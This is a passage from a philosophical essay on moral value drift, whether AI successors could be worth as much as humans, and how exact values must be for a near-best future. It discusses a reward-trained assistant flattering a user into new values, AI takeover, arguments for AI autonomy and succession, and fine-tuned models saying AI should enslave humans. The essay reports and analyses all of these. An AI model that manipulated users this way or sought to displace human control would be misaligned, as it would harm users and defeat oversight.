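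Their disagreement is largely about whether AI can help with hard philosophy soon enough. Shah's order of work is sensible if people can wait for the theory, but a company or country in a race may not think it can. Dai prefers an AI that refers to idealised humans instead of relying only on what its users currently say, because it could recognise and undo damage to its users' values. It would probably have to work that way from the start, because switching to this design after users' values had gone wrong would probably not restore them. Dai also grants a significant chance that people will be lucky, and that philosophy good enough for a decent future won't be so hard.

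### Drift in a single world culture

Robin Hanson thinks values have been going astray for more than a century, for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. He argues in *Our Big Oops* that humanity owes its success to cultural evolution, in which people copy one another and groups with useful customs outlast groups with harmful ones. *Cultural group selection follows Darwin's classic syllogism for the operation of selection* lists three conditions for this process: groups must differ, they must pass on their differences, and those differences must affect which groups succeed.

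The Price equation, a standard identity in evolutionary biology, helps to make Hanson's argument precise. Let *z* be how strongly a culture holds some norm, and *w* how many successors it leaves, with average *w̄*. From one generation to the next,

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*)/*w̄*

The first term represents selection between cultures. It is zero if every culture holds the norm equally strongly, or if all cultures do equally well. The second term represents change within cultures, whatever causes it.

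On Hanson's account, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures three hundred years ago. They changed slowly, and war, famine and disease often destroyed the ones that had picked up harmful customs. They have since merged into a few hundred national cultures and then into a single global elite culture, so *z* hardly varies. Cultures also rarely die now that the world is healthy, rich and peaceful, so *w* hardly varies either. The activists whom modern societies most admire keep pushing for large changes, so the second term stays big. Hanson exempts technology and business methods, which people can still vary and test separately. He worries about norms that nobody can easily change alone.

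Hanson's clearest example is falling birth rates. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. Small, insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, who double in number about every twenty years, would then take over. At that rate, half a million people would become half a billion in two centuries. Hanson predicts that these groups would also grow rich and peaceful, form a new monoculture and start to drift.

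*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, written after an interview with Hanson, accepts much of his diagnosis but finds his forecast about innovation weak. It quotes the cultural evolution researchers Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who think formal education and research institutions have made progress much less dependent on population size. Hanson answers that Boyd doesn't know the relevant economics. AI may matter more than either point, since Hanson agrees that cheap enough human-level AI could keep the economy growing as the population falls. He doubted such AI would arrive in the next 50 to 100 years, which the paper reasonably calls pessimistic.

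The best reply to Hanson, though, is that a norm can be maladaptive in his sense without being wrong. He calls a norm maladaptive when the lineages that follow it will dwindle. Among the likely results of drift he lists more leisure, travel and democracy, and less war and dominance, most of which many people would call progress. Hanson answers that anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs to have some. That is a good reason to keep a culture able to survive, but it doesn't make the norms that spread best the right ones. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* also points out a circularity. People want to save parts of their culture from natural selection, and Hanson blames that same resistance to selection for the decline.

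Part of Hanson's argument still holds. If selection no longer steers shared norms, they may change in any direction unless something else does. But the second term of the Price equation covers every change inside a culture, including both passing fashions and reforms that people adopted because they heard good reasons for them. Hanson would need a way to tell these apart to know whether modern norms are drifting or improving.

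### Telling corruption from improvement

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose perspective drift is a problem. The same question applies to persuasion, feedback and every other way values might change.

Suppose a woman called Nora believes that nobody may own a conscious digital mind. After ten years of talking to an AI assistant most days, she thinks ownership is fine as long as the minds are content. An honest assistant might have changed her mind by giving her accurate evidence and the best arguments on each side. A company that sells digital servants might have paid for an assistant that would persuade her. Or an assistant might have flattered her into the new view, even though nobody designed it to change her mind. Its developers trained it on users' ratings, and users gave higher ratings to conversations that made them feel comfortable about owning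 servants.

One test is whether Nora would have endorsed the change beforehand. She would have been appalled, so all three assistants fail the test, including the honest one. A change in the opposite direction would also fail if a contented owner would have been equally appalled to learn that she would one day free her servants. The test protects whichever view came first, along with any mistakes in it. A discussion on Forethought's podcast raised a similar concern, that people could lock in something mediocre if they throw out an AI's moral conclusions whenever they look weird.

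We could instead ask Nora afterwards whether she approves of the change. She is now happy with her new opinion, so both the paid assistant and the honest one pass. The more thoroughly the paid assistant has manipulated her, the more sincerely she will approve. We could make the test stricter by asking whether she still approves once she learns exactly how she came to change her mind. The paid assistant may then fail, because she might be furious about the money. But she might also say that the arguments were good, whoever paid for them, and her new values may be why she doesn't mind.

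The remaining test is whether Nora would approve of the process before it starts, without knowing where it will lead. This is the most promising of the three tests, and failing it is close to what most people mean by corruption. Nora could accept the honest assistant and still be surprised by her conclusions, which leaves room for moral progress. She would turn down the paid assistant if she knew who was paying. But the test covers only how she changed. She could still reach false beliefs through an excellent process or true ones through a crooked one, so passing the test doesn't guarantee that she changed for the better.

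It works least well for the flattering assistant. Nora would probably agree to "an adviser that learns from its users' feedback", but she would refuse "a system that has learned which thoughts make owners feel comfortable", even though both descriptions are true. To choose between them, she has to know which features of a conversation make it a good way to form moral beliefs. That is part of metaphilosophy, which Dai says nobody has worked out. Her idealised values also depend on what counts as good reflection, so appealing to them doesn't avoid the difficulty.

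Her standards for a good process may also shift during those ten years of conversation. Judging the process by her original standards would keep her from ever learning that they were too narrow, but the assistant has had ten years to shape her later ones. And if the change takes a century, as in Hanson's account, no one lives through enough of it to approve the whole process.

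## Whether a universe run by alien minds would be worth less

Nora's values changed, but she was still human at the end. Suppose instead that the digital servants come to run the world, and that humans die out or retire to a small part of it. The servants would then control every star within reach, and they might want almost nothing that people have ever wanted. Some writers think that nearly everything of value would disappear. Others think that the new rulers might do about as well as we would have, and suspect the pessimists of prejudice.

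### Yudkowsky's case for a human inheritance

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) thinks the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it descend, reliably and in detail, from human morals and the standards people use to revise those morals. He would welcome a galactic civilisation full of beings who look nothing like us and enjoy things we can't imagine, but he thinks it will come about only if that inheritance succeeds. If it fails, he expects a dull future. His usual example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the whole universe into them.

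Yudkowsky imagines three minds that each have almost every human value. One lacks only boredom, so it replays a single excellent experience until the end of time. Another knows which feelings people enjoy most but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without ever doing either. A third places no value on conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible. He calls value fragile because he thinks losing any one of these components would ruin nearly everything, but he doesn't claim that every loss would be so serious.

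One might expect any intelligent mind to have something like boredom, since exploring is useful. Yudkowsky answers that usefulness justifies only a limited amount of exploring, and a simple model bears him out. Each day a mind can either repeat the best experience it has found or try a new one, which is worth a random amount between 0 and 1. Suppose the best so far is worth *b* and *T* days remain after today. Trying something new costs an average of *b* − ½ today and adds an average of (1 − *b*)²/2 to every later day, so it is worth doing only while

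*T*(1 − *b*)²/2 > *b* − ½

A mind with a million days ahead of it searches for roughly a thousand days, until it finds an experience worth about 0.999, and then repeats that experience for the remaining 2,700 years or so. If it lived a hundred times as long, it would search for only about ten times as long.

People want a steady supply of new things for its own sake, and they are particular about what counts as new. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* points out that some things, such as the laws of physics, may repeat without being boring. But playing one level of a video game forever would be boring even if the colours changed slightly each time. A successor would have to inherit this sense of what counts as new as well as the desire for new things.

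Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligent mind would judge any new goal by the goals it already had, so it would not come to see its goal as worthless and pick a better one. This relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that great intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. He also thinks that people who pride themselves on welcoming every kind of mind rely on values of their own. A universe of paperclips would still appal them, because they would judge it by a standard that exists in human brains and that a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to adopt.

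In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a discussion of the essay, Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether it was terribly lucky that evolution produced good values here, if such values are so rare. Yudkowsky replied that evolution's path looks lucky only because we judge it by the values it gave us. That answers the question, but it also means that another species could feel just as lucky about its own history.

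A participant in the same discussion guessed which values other minds would share. Evolved aliens would very probably have something like pleasure and pain, because natural selection easily produces creatures that learn from reward. There was a moderate chance that they would have something like human boredom and a low chance that they would have a sense of humour. A paperclip maximiser that humans had built by mistake would have a moderate chance of pleasure and pain and a low chance of the other two. If these guesses are right, evolved aliens might make better successors than badly designed machines.

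### Objections to fragility

Yudkowsky's examples each remove one whole value and leave the rest intact. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* quotes an objection from the AI researcher Katja Grace, who argues that by the same reasoning one could call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. But AI systems that learn to draw faces almost never leave out the nose. If AI systems learn values in a similar way, they may make small errors everywhere without dropping anything important.

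The usual defence of fragility is that small errors in values become large ones under extreme optimization. Two people may agree about every option they ordinarily meet. But a mind powerful enough to rearrange galaxies has far more options, and the best option by one person's standard may be no better than a random one by the other's. So even if an AI system can produce ordinary faces, we would still need to know what it would make if it searched the whole universe for the most face-like object possible. Carlsmith thinks this argument needs a better account of when and why such agreement fails.

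The argument also assumes that somebody will search that hard and that nobody can stop them. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay accepted that a slightly wrong goal would produce a dull universe if one agent pursued it relentlessly, but thought the agent would need an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. Another imagined paperclip maximisers arising in different galaxies, with slightly different ideas of what a paperclip is, and thought the result might be quite interesting. Carlsmith is less enthusiastic about a world of competing staple-maximisers and thumb-tack-maximisers. Having many rulers prevents a single mistake from spreading everywhere, but the future will be good only if at least some of them want something good.

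### Whether machines would care about anyone else

Nate Soares, who has worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a related claim in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. To take pleasure in strange minds getting what they want is itself a value, and a mind can lack it. Christiano accepted this in the discussion that followed. What he disputed was that AI systems would care so little about humans that they would kill everyone to use their atoms. (He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent.)

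Christiano's evidence was that humans care slightly about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures can do nothing for them. He summarised Yudkowsky's explanation as a list of accidents: our ancestors needed to trade favours, couldn't keep exact track of favours or kinship, and used their own feelings to work out what others were feeling. On this account, aliens have perhaps a 5 per cent chance of being kind, and machines almost none. Christiano found the list unconvincing. He argued that humans are the only minds of this kind we have observed, and that their developing some kindness is some evidence that other minds would too. He added that very little kindness would be enough, because an AI could leave humanity alone by giving up a trillionth of the universe's resources.

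Soares doubted that even humans are kind in this way. He might pay $5 to give every fish what it wants, but he would rather spend the $5 on helping fish grow into creatures that understand friendship. An AI with a trace of concern for people might likewise turn them into something it preferred. Christiano replied that most people would try something else if they discovered that the creatures they were helping hated the help. Another commenter worried that an AI with a trace of kindness might also take a little pleasure in other beings' suffering, and so could treat people worse than an indifferent AI would.

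Whether an AI would spare humanity matters enormously to the people whose lives are at stake, but it has much less effect on how good the universe is, because an AI that leaves humanity a trillionth of the resources still decides how to use the rest.

### Descendants who were never going to agree with us

Hanson thinks that critics hold AI to a standard that human descendants would also fail. *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* argues that human culture is very flexible and has changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy over the last hundred thousand years. Hanson expects that pace to rise more than fifty-fold within the next century or so. He concludes that our descendants will soon have values very different from ours, whether or not anyone builds AI, and that some of us may live to come into conflict with them. He asks whether it can matter so much that AI descendants come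 from metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting. *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Hanson 2023) suggests that prejudice against metal minds explains part of the fear, and that dislike of change explains more of it.

Many of Hanson's readers answered that even humans very different from us would share far more of our values than an AI would. Hanson complained that they couldn't explain why. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* offers one possible reason in a dialogue between Hanson and a critic called Katja. Katja suggests that the values that change are mostly means to other things, and that core values, such as wanting to be happy, have changed much less because humans remain a particular kind of biological creature. Hanson replies that ancient people cared far less about happiness than we do.

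Katja's reason gets weaker as technology improves, because descendants who redesign their own minds need not remain any particular kind of biological creature. Until then it has some force, because hunger, pain and raising children help hold people's values in place, and a newly designed mind may lack these. Hanson is right that nobody should treat present values as the default outcome, but two futures can depart from our values by very different amounts. Someone who accepts his forecast could also conclude that both futures are bad.

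Hanson argues more convincingly that people in the past would have voted against most of the changes that produced the present if they had foreseen them. If those changes were good on the whole, our discomfort with a vividly described future, like Nora's with her later views, is poor evidence that that future would be worse.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from experience, is much more enthusiastic. In *The future of AI* (2026), he calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe". At an earlier event, described in Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it may one day be desirable and even necessary to grant advanced AI systems autonomy. He wants people to meet AI with courage, pride and a sense of adventure, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized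 control” of AI regulation based on fear*. He favours decentralised cooperation over central control, with people or machines pursuing different goals to their mutual benefit.

Even if succession is inevitable, that doesn't make it good. Farming may also have been inevitable, yet it left early farmers worse fed. Sutton's argument for cooperation is stronger, because agents with different goals can often do better by trading than by fighting. But people can trade only while they have something the machines want, and machines at peace with each other might still do nothing worthwhile with the galaxies.

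### Minds that matter and minds that do good

*Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* examines a 2018 post in which Christiano asked which AI systems we should be happy to have as our successors. He called an AI a "good successor" if he would rather put it in charge than take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction has a value of zero, a good successor must therefore achieve more than 90 per cent of the value that an aligned AI would.

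Christiano warned against confusing whether an AI deserves compassion with whether it would do good with the universe. An AI might deserve compassion because it can suffer, and yet do nothing good with the universe. People who compare AI systems with their children tend to assume that whatever the children do will be fine. He thought it just as realistic to compare AI systems with corporations, such as an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising some strange descendant of profit. Developers could also design such a system to seem sympathetic, so that anyone who questioned it would look like a monster.

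Even so, he thought some AI systems without human goals would pass his test. If people simulated a planet until intelligent life evolved there, and then gave its inhabitants control of the real world, their successors would resemble a civilisation that might have evolved anywhere. Christiano found the golden rule compelling here, because he would want aliens in our position to take the same risk for us. He also argued that if every civilisation handed control to a simulated one after testing whether it would do the same, the considerate civilisations would only be swapping places with one another, and none of them would have to run a 10 per cent risk of extinction. He called this plan completely insane, and noted that part of the case for it depends on how accurately the simulators could judge a civilisation's intentions.

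Christiano guessed that successors flourishing on their own terms might recover 25 per cent of the expected value that humanity would lose by failing to align its AI. He said that more thought might move the figure to 0 or above 90 per cent. He still strongly preferred an aligned AI because it would leave people free to change their minds, whereas a handover to even the most promising successor would be permanent.

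Alien minds might also have experiences that matter, whatever their goals. According to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, low estimates of their worth often depend on the stereotype of the paperclip maximiser. A civilisation of AI systems could contain a vast number of conscious minds with lives worth living. If there is a 70 per cent chance that these systems would be conscious, and their lives would be as good as ours if they are, doubt about their consciousness lowers the expected value by only 30 per cent.

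Christiano replied that good experiences will be scarce if nobody is trying to produce them. Suppose a paperclip maximiser uses a thousandth of its resources on conscious workers, who happen to have the best lives those resources could support. If value is proportional to the number of good lives, that universe is worth a thousandth of the best one. The workers might also be unhappy. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour efficiently, and an AI that didn't care about suffering might use it for the same purpose, which could make the future worse than an empty universe.

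Humans might not do much better than AI systems. Few people today devote their resources to creating as much happiness as possible, and a human civilisation could use its galaxies for status or comfort. A fair comparison therefore looks at what AI systems and people would actually do. The advantage of human control then depends on how much of their wealth people would eventually spend on doing good, and on whether AI systems would care about doing good.

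### If small differences are enough, humans may fail too

Carlsmith provisionally accepts Yudkowsky's argument and asks how many humans would meet its standard for good values. Some of his own friends endorse a life of perfect experiences in a machine, or see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience forever. Yudkowsky says either of these values would ruin the future. If Carlsmith's friends would still hold them after reflection, they are in effect paperclip maximisers from Yudkowsky's point of view.

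People who seem to agree can also want very different things when they have enough power. On most practical questions, utilitarians who care about both happiness and suffering agree with those who care only about suffering. But if they could arrange a whole universe, the first group would fill it with bliss, while the second might prefer to leave it empty. Even people who all want to maximise pleasure might settle on slightly different ideas of the best pleasure, and each would then regard the others' universes as nearly worthless. Self-interest divides people too, since Bob wants good things for himself and Sally wants them for herself.

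The process of reflection doesn't obviously favour humans either. Soares expects the first AI minds to have conflicting impulses, with final goals that depend on accidents in how those conflicts are resolved. Carlsmith observes that this is also a fair description of people. If no moral truth guides reflection, people with different starting points could end up with very different values for the same reasons. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that I can trust only my present self, because even reading a book or falling in love might change me slightly. Carlsmith doesn't believe this or attribute it to Yudkowsky, and he thinks many people would make a far better universe than a paperclip maximiser would. But he wants those who rely on fragility to explain why their argument doesn't lead to that conclusion.

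Someone who trusts people but not machines could say that people would agree if they reflected well enough. Nobody has established this empirical claim, and Smith gave up trying to prove something similar. Such a person could instead say that values only have to be roughly right and nearly all human values are close enough. This is more plausible, but then some AI systems may be close enough too, especially if they learned their values from people.

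She could also decide not to trust anyone with everything. Carlsmith points out that societies have never depended on everyone having identical values. They rely partly on checks and balances, so people don't need to know what their neighbours would do with absolute power. On this view, much of the danger from AI is that it could create a sudden, enormous imbalance of power. A reader of his essay went further, arguing that adding powerful agents with different values doesn't necessarily make us worse off. Ordinary population growth adds such agents all the time, yet he doubted that he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. He accepted that AI systems might be different if they were warlike or formed a coalition against humans. Good values also need some power behind them, and human values might not keep theirs for long if machines do all the work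 and all the fighting.

### What present AI systems seem to value

It would help to know how far trained AI systems' values are from ours. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure those values in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single ranking could explain the answers. Larger models chose more consistently, and their rankings resembled one another more closely. Some rankings were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that lives in some countries are worth several times as much as lives in others.

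Critics doubt that such tests measure settled values. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, from the same year, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that small changes in the format of a question could change the preferences a model appeared to have. Tests that force a model to choose between two lives also don't let it answer that they matter equally, so a long series of these choices may make a slight preference look like a considered view.

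There is evidence that further training can also disturb a model's apparent values. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then sometimes said that AI systems should enslave humans.

These results fit neither picture of alien minds very well. The models have absorbed a lot of human morality from human writing, so they seem unlike minds drawn at random. But a little training can lead them to give immoral answers, and nobody has seen what any of them would choose after long reflection and with the power to rearrange galaxies.

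### If someone else would fill the space

How much value would be lost if humanity died out also depends on how alien values compare with ours. MacAskill's comparison of survival with flourishing treats a future without survival as worth roughly nothing, which is reasonable if the galaxies would stay empty. But another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, or aliens might settle the space instead. A reader of Carlsmith's essay compared us with the Neanderthals, whose disappearance he saw as little evidence that the world took a much worse path. He thought what matters is whether there are still beings who want to increase welfare and can do so.

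Let *r* be the share of humanity's potential territory that others would fill in our absence, and let *k* be how much value they would get from it compared with us. If a human future is worth 1, and we set aside what people alive now would lose, the value of preventing extinction is

1 − *rk*

If others would fill three-quarters of the space and use it exactly as well as we would, the value of preventing extinction falls by 75 per cent, to 0.25. It falls by 7.5 per cent if they would do only a tenth as well, and hardly at all if Yudkowsky is right about them. If they would do one and a half times as well as we would, the value is negative, meaning the universe would be better off without us.

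Nobody knows either number, but the calculation shows why it matters how humanity ends. A plague that killed only humans would leave space open to whoever came next, while an AI that replaced us would probably expand and take it. If others would fill three-quarters of the space and use it as well as we would, the future after a plague would be worth three-quarters as much as the one we would have made. The future after a takeover by an AI that values nothing worthwhile would be worth almost nothing, because the AI would shut out aliens as well as us.

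## How exact values must be for the future to be near its best

Yudkowsky's claim that losing one part of human values could ruin nearly everything is alarming only if a near-best future requires very exact values. Decent values might be enough. A rich civilisation that lets people live as they like might come close to the best possible future without first settling the hard questions of ethics. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this view easygoing liberalism. On this view, common-sense utopia, with its hundred billion free and happy people, is already a mostly-great future.

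They think this is probably mistaken. They call a moral view "easygoing" if it ranks a wide range of futures close to the best, and "fussy" if it ranks very few there. A view counts as fussy if something like 1 per cent or less of surviving futures would be mostly-great, assuming people tried no harder than they do now to bring about whatever is best. Even on a fussy view, people might still reach a near-best future by aiming for it, or by trading with others who want different things.

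### Three mistakes in a pleasant world

Common-sense utopia could have the wrong number of people. Suppose its resources could support either a million lives with a welfare of 100 each or a billion lives with a welfare of 1 each. On the total view, which adds up everyone's welfare, the larger population is ten times better. On a critical-level view, a life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some positive level. If that level is 2, the small population is worth 98 million and the large one is worth minus a billion. A society that chose the small population would lose 90% of the possible value if the total view is right, and one that chose the large population would do worse than creating nobody if the critical-level view is right. Its citizens would have no complaint, because the people it should have created would not exist.

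It could also treat digital minds wrongly, as the owners of the contented servants do. The population question makes that case harder to judge, because a servant that runs for only an afternoon may enjoy every minute and still have too little welfare over its whole life to reach the critical level.

The third mistake concerns what makes a life go well. Hedonists think only conscious experience matters. Objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge, friendship and beauty, and preference theorists think a life goes well when you get what you want. Today the choice between these theories mostly makes little practical difference, because money, health and education help on all three accounts. But people who can design minds will have to choose between them. They could fill the galaxies with what Moorhouse and MacAskill call happiness machines, which feel constant bliss but have no autonomy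 and never grow. An objective-list theorist might see almost nothing of value there. If the hedonists are right, a galaxy full of friendship and achievement might waste resources that could have produced far more bliss.

A society might also ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, as most countries ban most recreational drugs. It might care too little about later generations. If it discounts welfare by 2 per cent a year, a benefit five centuries away counts for about one 20,000th as much as the same benefit now. It might also make the wrong choice about whether to settle other star systems or leave them alone. On questions like these, there is often no choice that every reasonable view would count as safe.

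Moorhouse and MacAskill find such mistakes plausible partly because people have made so many already. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, and often these wrongs weren't obvious even to the victims. Most moral outlooks also imply that something is seriously wrong today. Someone who thinks abortion is killing sees more than 70 million deaths a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. Someone who cares about animals sees tens of billions of them living in misery on farms. Anyone who accepts even one of these outlooks has to admit that a society can go badly wrong without most of its members noticing.

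### Multiplying the factors

To show how one mistake could outweigh many successes, Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that the value of the future is a product:

*V* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ

Each factor measures how well the future does on one issue, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. A future with factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 has an average factor of 0.78, but its value, the product of the factors, is only 0.021.

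With five factors, the average value is (½)⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of only 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile has a value of 0.48. If the latter is treated as the best feasible future, a mostly-great future needs at least half its value, 0.24, and only about 1.5 per cent of futures reach that. The definition actually places the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile, where the value is 0.64, and only about 0.6 per cent of futures reach half of that.

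The obvious objection is that the model assumes what it is supposed to show. The result changes a great deal with the rule for combining the factors:

| How five factors combine | Average value | Value at the 99.9th percentile | Futures reaching half of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| Multiplied, all five always equal | 0.17 | 0.995 | 13% |
| Averaged, independent | 0.50 | 0.87 | 69% |

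The factors might well be correlated, because a society that thinks carefully about population will probably think carefully about welfare too. Perfect correlation makes mostly-great futures about eight times as common, though they remain a minority. If success on one issue can make up for failure on another, most futures are mostly-great. If abundance and freedom guaranteed that every factor was at least 0.8, the lowest possible product would be 0.33 and nearly every future would be mostly-great.

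Moorhouse and MacAskill give some reasons to multiply the factors. A person with good health, money and close friends may still have a poor life because of severe depression. A universe of happy, free clones could fall far short of the best if diversity matters, and so could a diverse universe of happy drones if autonomy matters. These examples make multiplication plausible for some pairs of goods, but they don't show how many factors there are, or how often a free and rich society would score close to zero on one of them. The model explains how a future could do well on most issues and still be poor overall, but it is weak evidence that most futures are like that.

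### When value grows with resources

Their other argument, which doesn't depend on a list of possible mistakes, is about how the most value a civilisation could achieve changes as it gains resources. On a linear view, such as the total view, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. Each region of the universe adds its own value, whatever happens elsewhere.

On a linear view, a mostly-great future has to use most of the resources within reach, and use them in nearly the best way. Civilisation could affect about 20 billion galaxies. If nobody else would put the others to good use, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future. The share of resources used and the efficiency of their use also multiply, so a civilisation that used 70 per cent of the resources at 70 per cent of the best possible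 efficiency would score 0.49 and fall just short of a mostly-great future.

The second demand is harder to meet if the best use of resources is much better than an ordinary good one. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the distribution is fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses are enormously better than almost all the rest. A linear view values each region separately, so on that view the best plan is to find the arrangement of matter that produces the most value per unit of resources and repeat it everywhere. A civilisation that wasn't looking for that arrangement would be unlikely to build something nearly as good by chance.

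Moorhouse and MacAskill support this with reports of extraordinary experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would have made the trade. They also cite a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy in which more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about minds that nobody has built, and it concerns how intense experiences are, not how many resources it takes to produce them.

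Uncertainty strengthens their case, though. Someone who thinks the best use is equally likely to be ten times or ten thousand times as good as an ordinary one should expect it to be about 5,000 times as good. She could reject the second requirement only if she were fairly confident that ordinary happy lives produce value almost as efficiently as anything can. Even then, a civilisation that stayed near home would fail the first requirement.

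### When value has a ceiling

On a linear view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people find this absurd. Common-sense utopia fits inside one solar system, and about 10²² stars are within reach, so even a tiny chance of getting most of them is worth more. On a bounded view, value approaches a ceiling, so a civilisation might get most of the way there with a small part of the universe, which seems to make this the natural view for an easygoing liberal.

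Much depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, which is probably vast and home to many other civilisations, humanity adds only a little to a very large total. Let the universe's value be *x*/(*x* + 1,000,000), where *x* is the amount of good in it. If others have already produced a million units and the best human future would add one more, a human future that adds half a unit gets 50.00001 per cent of the possible gain. The curve is almost straight over such a short stretch, so in practice this view sets the same standard for a near-best future as a linear one.

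The ceiling could instead apply to the difference humanity makes. The amount of good elsewhere then becomes irrelevant, and if the ceiling is low enough, common-sense utopia can come close to it. But such views sometimes imply that we should choose the worse of two gambles, even when the other gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of goodness and a better chance of reaching some.

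Even for someone who accepts this, it matters how the view combines goods and bads. Let *g* be the amount of good in humanity's future and *b* the amount of bad. Let *v* be a function that rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling as good increases. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two rules:

- separate: *v*(*g*) + *v*(−*b*)
- joint: *v*(*g* − *b*)

For illustration, let *v*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + |*x*|), and let one unit of good be the amount in common-sense utopia, which then has a value of 0.5. Suppose one future has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and a second has 5 units of good and no bad. The separate rule gives the first 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 and the second 0.83, so it ranks the smaller, flawless future higher. The joint rule gives the first *v*(9) = 0.90 and the second 0.83, so it ranks the first higher.

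Suppose civilisation spreads to all 10²² stars and everything goes wonderfully except around one star, where things are as bad as common-sense utopia is good. On the separate rule, the good is worth almost exactly 1 and the single bad star is worth −0.5, so the total falls just short of 0.5. A flaw in one part in 10²² is therefore enough to stop the future from being mostly-great. The same share of the world's present wealth, about $400 trillion, would be four millionths of a cent. If bads have no lower limit, or a much lower one, an even smaller flaw would be enough. So although this view makes it easy to secure enough good things, it requires eliminating almost all bad ones.

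On the joint rule, a third of the stars could be bad and the future would still be almost perfect. This view is easygoing, but it has problems of its own. Suppose a million galaxies of suffering cancel out some number of flourishing galaxies, so the total is zero. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star then raises the future's value from 0 to 0.5, just as it would if there were no suffering galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such a relatively small change shouldn't take a future from no better than extinction to mostly-great.

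They also find troubling implications whether or not there is a limit to how bad a future can be. If there is a limit, then in a terrible enough world the joint rule makes it acceptable to take a gamble with an even chance of vastly more suffering and an even chance of enough good to cancel the existing badness. If there is no limit, a tiny chance of an astronomically bad future can outweigh a large chance of a near-best one, and the view may imply that extinction is preferable.

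The essay's claim that separate counting is at least as natural as joint counting is open to question. A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, asked whether the units to be counted separately are moments, lives, galaxies or something else. If the unit is a moment, every headache in a happy galaxy counts as a bad, and enough headaches will ruin the whole future, whereas if the unit is a life, a happy life with a headache in it counts as a good. Easygoing liberals can fairly say that the extreme sensitivity to bads comes from a choice about how to count that they have no reason to make.

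The same reader proposed multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that levels off. This resembles a view first proposed by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, and it avoids the sudden jump because adding one happy star system hardly changes the average. The reply conceded that point but listed other problems. The view would still have to consider only humanity's contribution, it would make the value of one group depend on whether unrelated groups exist, and it would probably imply that near-term extinction is very good in expectation.

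Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft from MacAskill's work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, gives a different reason for a ceiling on value. It holds that variety is valuable in itself, so the millionth copy of a wonderful life adds less than the first. Each life or experience contributes to a region in a landscape of possible kinds, and each region can contribute only a limited amount. In a toy version with nine kinds, a universe that repeats one kind is worth at most 6, while a varied universe can approach 9. A future worth 6 would have two-thirds of the maximum value, which would make it mostly-great. But in the full theory, the landscape would have at least trillions of trillions of regions, and one kind of life would reach hardly any of them.

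The saturation view therefore sets an upper limit on how good a future can be, but few futures come close to that limit. In a follow-up also titled *The Saturation View*, MacAskill says that even a future of joyful and very diverse lives could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all those lives were recognisably human in origin and the rest of the landscape of possible lives stayed empty. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from identical best lives to varied ones makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill answers that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake already accepts trade-offs of this kind. A harder problem is that in an infinite universe, other civilisations may already have filled every region of the landscape. Forethought accepts that this may be our situation, in which case nothing we did would add more than an infinitesimal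 amount of value.

Some easygoing views therefore remain defensible, but they must combine a low ceiling, a focus on humanity's own contribution, and some way of netting bads against goods. Each requirement is a drawback, though fussy views have drawbacks too. If someone is more certain that common-sense utopia is better than a 0.001 per cent chance of eutopia than she is of any abstract principle, she can reasonably keep that judgement and accept an awkward theory. But Moorhouse and MacAskill's survey shows that valuing happiness and freedom isn't enough to make a view easygoing.

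### Averaging across moral views

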